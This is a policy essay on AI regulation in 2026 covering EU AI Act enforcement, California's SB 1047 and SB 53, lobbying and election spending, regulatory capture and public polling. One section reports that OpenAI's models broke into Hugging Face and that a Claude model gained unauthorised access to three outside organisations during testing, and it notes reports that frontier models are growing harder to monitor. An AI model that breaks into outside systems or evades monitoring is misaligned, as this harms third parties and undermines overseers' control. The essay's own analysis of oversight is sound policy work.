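Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It therefore had to find its own way to meet the duties on transparency and copyright.

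Microsoft and Amazon could stay out of the White House accord without having to explain why. Meta did not sign the EU code but still has to obey the AI Act, so it must show by other means that it meets the same duties, without knowing in advance what officials will accept. The European Commission promises less paperwork for companies that sign and says it will focus on whether they follow the code.

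Signing the code doesn't protect a company from enforcement. CSET writes that regulators will presume a company following the code complies with the Act, but the signatories acknowledge in the code that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had followed every step and still find that it had broken the law.

### The first four months of enforcement

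The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. Models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have another year to comply, until August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The extension should matter little at the frontier, where companies replace their models every few months.

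| Power | Article of the Act | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Requests since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | None |
| Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Fine a company | 101 | None |

This range of powers is close to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and it includes the intermediate sanctions that the American government lacks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. A laboratory that expected to gain more than the fine by launching early might accept it, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger threat.

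Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office's approach was "very cooperative" before August. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

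Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that not every provider had received the request about security, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. It is efficient to leave out companies that have answered informally, and doing so gives others a reason to be open. But outsiders can't tell whether a company was left out because it had already answered the questions well or because officials had become too comfortable with it.

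### Two break-ins and the research exemption

The first serious test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the other, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during Anthropic's testing.

Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the blog post, but then the reporting system would have given officials no advance warning.

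In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted in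 November.

OpenAI and Anthropic have replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An investigation could fail because the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A sensible argument supports that reading. A model that attacks strangers in a test may do the same after its release, and a company can hardly assess the finished product without considering how it behaved earlier.

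The code covers development more clearly than the Act does. Its signatories, who include both companies, recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But the code can't create new legal duties, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI* notes. If the exemption applies to this testing, the commitment to manage risks during it is only voluntary, like the commitments made to the White House.

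### Access to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's duties for these models. It isn't clear that any EU body has ever used Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Anthropic's restricted technology after the American export directive in June, while Cisco, Dragos and some other early testers kept Mythos Preview. The Commission responded that such export controls shouldn't be discriminatory.

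ENISA had access to the newer Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The agency already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier attributing the Mythos access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic".

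The AI Office's new powers may have helped, since they had begun five weeks earlier, but no public evidence shows that the office used them to get the model. Those powers couldn't have overridden the American directive. ENISA's access may not help the AI Office, because ENISA is a separate cybersecurity agency and it isn't known whether it shares its test results.

### What legal backing has added

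Legal backing helped most clearly when the AI Office decided that the voluntary documents were inadequate. Unlike CAISI, it could then formally request answers under threat of a fine.

So far, though, the law has produced more questions than public findings. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of any frontier model, and no company is known to have changed or delayed a model because of the law. UK AISI, which has no such powers, published far more about its July incident, but it already held the transcripts, while the AI Office has to get them from the companies.

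Capacity may become the bigger problem. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 people in 2025, but the office also promotes AI innovation, so only some of them work on frontier safety. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Unredacted reports are of limited use if officials can't tell whether they are true. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three policy groups, joined by two members of the Parliament and several researchers, warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results.

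### Negotiating rules with the companies that must follow them

Companies that help to write a code will push for steps they already take, and they know more about the technology than most of the other participants. Defenders of the code can reply that the law still imposes the duties. If OpenAI left the code, it would still have to assess and reduce its models' risks, so companies can't weaken the rules by threatening to leave.

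That reply is less convincing if the code is too weak. Since the Commission checks signatories mainly against the code, anything the companies persuaded the drafters to remove will probably get less attention, even if the Act covers it. The AI Office can demand more, and the Commission can write common rules if it finds a code inadequate. But if the AI Office often demanded more from signatories than the code requires, companies would have less reason to sign.

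The public evidence doesn't establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. It shows that companies had privileged access and that some provisions became weaker, but not that the access caused the weakening. Independent experts drafted the code, and the final text was still demanding enough for Meta to reject it. Even a somewhat weakened code gives the AI Office forecasts, model reports and incident reports that it might not otherwise get in this form.

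Outsiders have some means of catching a regulator that becomes too lenient. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on the models, and a separate one for whistleblowers. Campaign groups helped to draft the code, but they have no right to read the unredacted reports or join the AI Office's discussions with a laboratory, so the arrangement falls well short of the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Complaints about most of what happens inside a laboratory will have to come from its own staff.

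## Lobbying and election spending on American AI law

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so companies lobby over whether Congress should pass one and what the states may do in the meantime. Critics on both sides of the argument raise concerns about regulatory capture. Some say the industry keeps the rules weak, while others say the largest laboratories want strict rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them.

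### What two studies of capture measured

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows in how many interviews the experts named each channel of industry influence as important.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
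|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or otherwise influencing them | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts that officials need | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
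| Media capture | Influencing news coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Paying for campaigns, or offering speaking slots and other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence.

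In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology. They counted 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. They grouped the mechanisms into five categories, of which the most common were influence on public debate and evasion of the law. In the evasion category, companies most often disregarded existing laws (17%) or misinterpreted them (14%), though Birhane and colleagues don't make clear what these are percentages of.

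The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying was mentioned in 40% of the first 25 articles, which researchers had shared in a private forum, but in only 3% of the other 75, which were Reuters stories published around the time of three AI summits. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common until they had discussed the article.

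Some of the 27 mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For example, a company that breaks copyright law hasn't changed the law or won over an official.

Birhane and colleagues don't claim that any mechanism caused a policy. Interviews can't show this, because an expert who knows that a lobbyist met a senator's staff still doesn't know what the senator would have done otherwise. Researchers could get better evidence by tracing a single provision to see who wanted it removed, when it was removed, and what else could explain the removal. This is possible in California because the legislature passed two bills on the same subject a year apart.

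### California's two bills

The California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
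| Before release | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release the model if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a report on the model, including the company's assessment of catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
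| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have made companies legally responsible for releasing only models that were safe enough, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough. For a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The larger fine would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

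| Laboratory | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and called for federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead, and welcomed the signed law |
| Google | Opposed it | Said little in its own name, while trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill |
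| Meta | Opposed it | Called the signed law a positive step |

Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported SB 1047.

Lobbying certainly changed SB 1047 before it reached Newsom, and the best-documented influence on its text came from Anthropic, the laboratory friendliest to the bill. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener largely did both and publicly credited Anthropic with some of the amendments.

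Newsom's veto is harder to explain. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investment firms wanted it, but so did Nancy Pelosi, other Democrats in Congress, and some academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Newsom objected that the bill covered large models even in low-risk uses and ignored small ones that might be just as dangerous. His point about small models suggests broader rules, which the companies hadn't asked for. But he may also have used the objection to justify doing what they wanted.

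Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are the core of SB 53, so the bill's approach had a source other than lobbyists. The report also favoured outside checks on companies' claims about their models, and an earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement in the final weeks. The experts' advice can't explain the change, and the industry had long opposed mandatory audits, so lobbying is the most likely cause.

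Whether this amounts to capture depends on what the public lost. Dropping the ban on unreasonably risky releases was defensible, since nobody had agreed on how much risk was reasonable and a court would have had to guess. The argument for dropping audits is weaker, because SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions truthfully, and without an auditor the state has few ways to check whether they have.

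### New York and the federal override

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill's text with that of California's law. The compromise she signed in December 2025 has no such ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the compromise, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

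The industry had six months to lobby Hochul, and the law became weaker. But a governor could also have a good reason to match California's rules, since filing two sets of paperwork about the same model costs money without making anyone safer.

Companies that dislike differing state laws can also ask Congress to override them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add an override to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that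 no president or agency can erase a state law and has contested every such federal move since then.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

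The draft was stronger on audits than SB 53, so a company could support it either to get one demanding national rule or to avoid state laws for three years. Asking whether the company would still support the audits without the freeze on state laws, or the freeze without the audits, would help distinguish the two motives. Anthropic gave a partial answer that month. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company told Congress not to block state laws unless Congress also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

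Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that, by September, agreement on federal AI rules that year was almost unimaginable. Congress has still not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

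### The money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write these laws, mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a light national framework in place of state laws. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. On the other side, a network called Public First campaigns for AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

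In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such an announcement can discourage other legislators before anybody votes, and that effect would not show up in a count of races won and lost.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed their tactics because voters disliked the industry. On 3 November, their biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they backed, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

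The fullest count combines AI with cryptocurrency, whose companies ran a similar campaign. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' committees spent $250 million on the midterms. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which the committees spent money, and the committees' side had lost nine. The committees had spent $74.7 million (about 73%) on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds that the committees won in safe seats, where their candidates would have won anyway.

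The money may have had an effect despite these numbers. Democrats did well across the country, so many Republicans in close races would have lost however a committee spent its money. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' anger about data centres also helped decide some important races. A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can still buy a meeting once they are in Congress.

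Stigler argued that an industry gets its way because voters don't notice and a politician who refuses it gains little, but in 2026 some voters did notice. The committees' failure in competitive seats is evidence against the simplest version of capture, in which a rich industry uses money to control the legislature. It is much weaker evidence about the channels that most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, since experts named donations and gifts as important in only four of the 17 interviews.

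### When the safety rules are the suspected capture

Economists call the opposite strategy raising rivals' costs. A large company supports an expensive rule because its smaller competitors will suffer more from it. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, describes how sincere campaigners help such companies by persuading lawmakers that a danger is serious, which gives lobbyists a chance to shape the resulting law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn for help to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own.

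If a rule cost $10 million a year to follow, compliance would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, 2% at one with $500 million, and 200% at a start-up with $5 million. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million.

History gives some reason to doubt that technology companies lobby for rules to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that they have rarely done so in recent decades. Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve particular interests. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where the accusation that the industry had captured taxi regulation helped to legitimise deregulating ride-hailing.

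### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments for frontier laboratories, independent audits, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block training or a release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they wouldn't work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

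Sacks came to the government from venture capital, which makes its money from start-ups. He had already said in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But critics who want more regulation have made a similar complaint about Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supported regulation but didn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

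Amodei's sincerity and the list of winners can't settle the matter. It is more useful to ask what a provision would require its sponsor to do that it doesn't already do, whether it exempts small companies, who decides if a company has complied, and whether a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well.

| Provision | It would look protective if | It would look public-spirited if |
|---|---|---|
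| Risk assessments | Small or lightly customised models needed them | Only frontier laboratories had to do them |
| Independent audits | Laboratories chose the auditors and wrote the standard | A public body set the standard and could reject an auditor |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | They depended on the company for their jobs | They reported to the government and the company couldn't remove them |
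| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Companies that were still catching up had to wait too | It applied only to the most capable models |
| Power to block | The threshold suited the companies that drafted it | Officials applied one published threshold to everyone and gave reasons |

Sacks's objection is weakest if the plan covers only frontier laboratories, because a business that adapts a small model for its accounts department wouldn't have to do anything. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. If Congress extended the same duties to small models for that reason, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

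The wait is the hardest provision to explain as protection from competitors. A laboratory three months ahead of its nearest rival could lose that lead if only its model were capable enough to trigger a 90-day wait, and would merely keep it if both had to wait. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, so a legal minimum of 60 days would be more than four times as long. Still, a wait that binds every leading laboratory would spare all of them some of the burden of racing. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day as Amodei.

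Placing evaluators inside the laboratories would also put most of the burden on the biggest companies. The risk there is closer to what Kwak calls cultural capture, since an evaluator who spends two years at Anthropic may come to think like its staff.

The evidence on the power to block models is the least favourable to Anthropic. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the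 result. The draft would also override some state laws.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in Anthropic's draft resemble those in SB 53. California uses them to define the risks a company must assess and explain, while the draft would use them to limit when the government may act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan. The draft could also have protected Anthropic from another directive like the one in June. A high threshold for blocking a model restrains the government and doesn't hurt small competitors, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleges. The draft therefore fits Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture better than Stigler's theory.

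However, trying to shape a law doesn't amount to capture, and this attempt went badly. Safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it, and that his team had gone further than it should have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, congressional offices had asked a frontier laboratory to help draft the law that would govern it, and the public found out only because somebody leaked the draft.

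## Public pressure on governments and laboratories

Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill after it leaked and safety advocates objected. Public pressure can work quickly on a company that cares about its reputation. It is harder to show that pressure changes how governments oversee laboratories, or that such changes last.

### Quiet politics

Salience is how much public attention an issue gets. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters think about these rules, and organised managers mostly got the ones they wanted. They had less success with executive pay, which makes people angry. Culpepper attributes managers' influence more to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than to campaign donations. When an issue is salient, a legislator who defers to managers may lose votes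 at the next election.

The political scientist Mark A. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. But the issues that unite all of business are often ones that voters already notice, so the finding may not apply to a laboratory that lobbies on its own to change a single clause.

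Americans argue about AI constantly, but much of its oversight still gets little public attention. Many people have an opinion on whether AI is dangerous, but very few have one on who should accredit a laboratory's auditor. A company can therefore lose the public argument and still get the clause it wants. Public attention to an issue can change, as FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) points out in presenting a collection of articles on Culpepper's idea of quiet politics. Campaigners can try to interest the public in a dull clause, while companies try to prevent this.

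In the earlier model of capture, a regulator looks away when the benefit of doing so, b, exceeds the expected loss, pL, where p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if exposed. Public attention raises L. If b is 2, p is 0.1 and L is 10, the expected loss is 1, so the regulator looks away. If a scandal raises L to 25, the expected loss becomes 2.5 and the regulator no longer looks away.

### When users reward honest regulators

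*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the behaviour of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules, which is expensive. In this evolutionary model, people copy whoever is doing better without having to work out the best strategy, so successful behaviour spreads.

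Regulators in this model need a reason to do their job. One solution is to reward them directly for regulating well, and the other is for users to trust AI only when the regulator has a good record. Alalawi and colleagues find that this conditional trust leads to effective regulation and safe products, provided that regulating isn't too expensive.

A simplified version shows where that condition comes from. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which builds on the same model, suggests that a tax on AI sales could fund the regulator. Let f be the income from the tax if everybody buys, c the cost of enforcement, and s the share of users who check the regulator's record before buying. A regulator that enforces the rules keeps f − c. One that doesn't saves c but loses the careful users, so it keeps (1 − s)f. Enforcement pays when

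f − c > (1 − s)f, or sf > c

If f is 10 and c is 3, more than 30% of users have to be careful. If careful users notice a lazy regulator only with probability a, the condition becomes saf > c. If a is 0.5, more than 60% of users have to be careful. If a is 0.25, the condition isn't met even when every user is careful, because 0.25 × 10 is less than 3.

The original model avoids this problem by assuming that users can see the regulator's record. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds the media, which can investigate developers or regulators and advise users whom to trust. Good investigations also cost money, so the media need an incentive to do them. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often, and concludes that checking has to be easy, because otherwise companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

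These models fit frontier AI only loosely. Congress funds CAISI, and few people check CAISI's record before deciding whether to use ChatGPT. An attack on a water plant would also hurt people who had never bought the AI model used in it, so users protecting themselves wouldn't protect everyone. Voters could take the users' place by punishing a government whose regulator is lazy, but only if they knew about it and cared enough to let it affect their vote.

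### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for not slowing down. The interviews ended the day before the White House accord, so the poll can't show whether the accord reassured anyone.

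Quinnipiac University asked a more alarming question that month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds these up and concludes that 73% believe there is a risk to human survival. Most of them probably do, but the question was about what "could potentially" happen, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely. In another poll, taken around the start of June, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

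Roser compared five surveys with random samples, leaving out the many online polls that anyone can join. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The table shows four of the surveys. In the fifth, by Gallup, 9% had a positive view.

| Survey in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
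| Quinnipiac, March | AI will do more harm: 55% | AI will do more good: 34% |
| Annenberg, June and July | Negative effect on the country over ten years: 42% | Positive effect: 17% |
| Ipsos, October | "Extremely bad" for society: 17% | "Extremely good": 2% |

The positive share depends heavily on the choices offered. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% of people chose it. The Ipsos row contains only the most extreme answers. On policy, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.

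Public concern about AI isn't new, however. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. A rise in general concern is therefore unlikely to explain why politicians began to pay much more attention to AI in 2026. Worry may instead have become more intense or more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals now worry about this, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives have stayed at about 45%.

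People can also worry about AI without voting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of the 3,008 voters in the June poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but still left AI off that list. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey from April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for the cost of living.

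Jain's headline is a little unfair, because someone who can't pay the rent may care about extinction and still vote on rent. These figures also predate July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and AI may have become a higher priority for voters since then. Even so, a voter angry about AI would have trouble deciding whom to vote against. In the September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

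### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In the first of four recent attempts to apply pressure, opponents urged the Senate to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the House had passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress, and child-safety groups and musicians also campaigned.

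Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the ban, with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. Critics said the exceptions were too weak. Within about a day, Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Pressure very likely caused this result. Blackburn changed sides right after objections from the people the exceptions were supposed to satisfy. But fewer senators opposed the ban than the margin suggests. Once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

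Public alarm about frontier AI probably had little to do with the vote. The governors and attorneys general were defending their power to make and enforce laws, and Tennessee already had a law against copying musicians' voices. Many Republicans dislike federal interference in state affairs on any subject. The campaign succeeded by connecting an obscure clause to children, music and states' rights, which people already cared about.

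The vote left states free to impose new duties on laboratories, as California did with SB 53, but imposed none itself. Supporters of the ban kept pushing for it. According to a commentary on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre, a draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked by late November and the White House had put it on hold. Trump signed an order in December, but the state laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

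### Sixty British lawmakers write to Google DeepMind

At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google promised to be open about its models' risks and about any part governments played in testing them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In late August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise. They wanted the company to publish safety reports on the day it releases a model and to name the outside bodies that tested it.

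A Google spokesperson told *Time* that the company was keeping its commitments. Google then published a safety document for Gemini 3 Pro on the day the model launched in November 2025, meeting part of the lawmakers' request.

The letter may not explain why Google started publishing safety documents on time, because Google had already done so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, about four weeks before the letter. Earlier pressure may have helped, as journalists and campaigners had been complaining since the spring. The EU's duties for these models could also explain the change, since they began the day after the Deep Think launch and Google had agreed to sign the code of practice. Google may also have just fixed a slow internal process.

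The lawmakers had no British law to invoke. In California, a laboratory that publishes three weeks late risks a fine under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development, should that become necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

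Employees can put unusual pressure on a laboratory because they know what happens inside it and are hard to replace. In this case, though, many of their employers agreed with them. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

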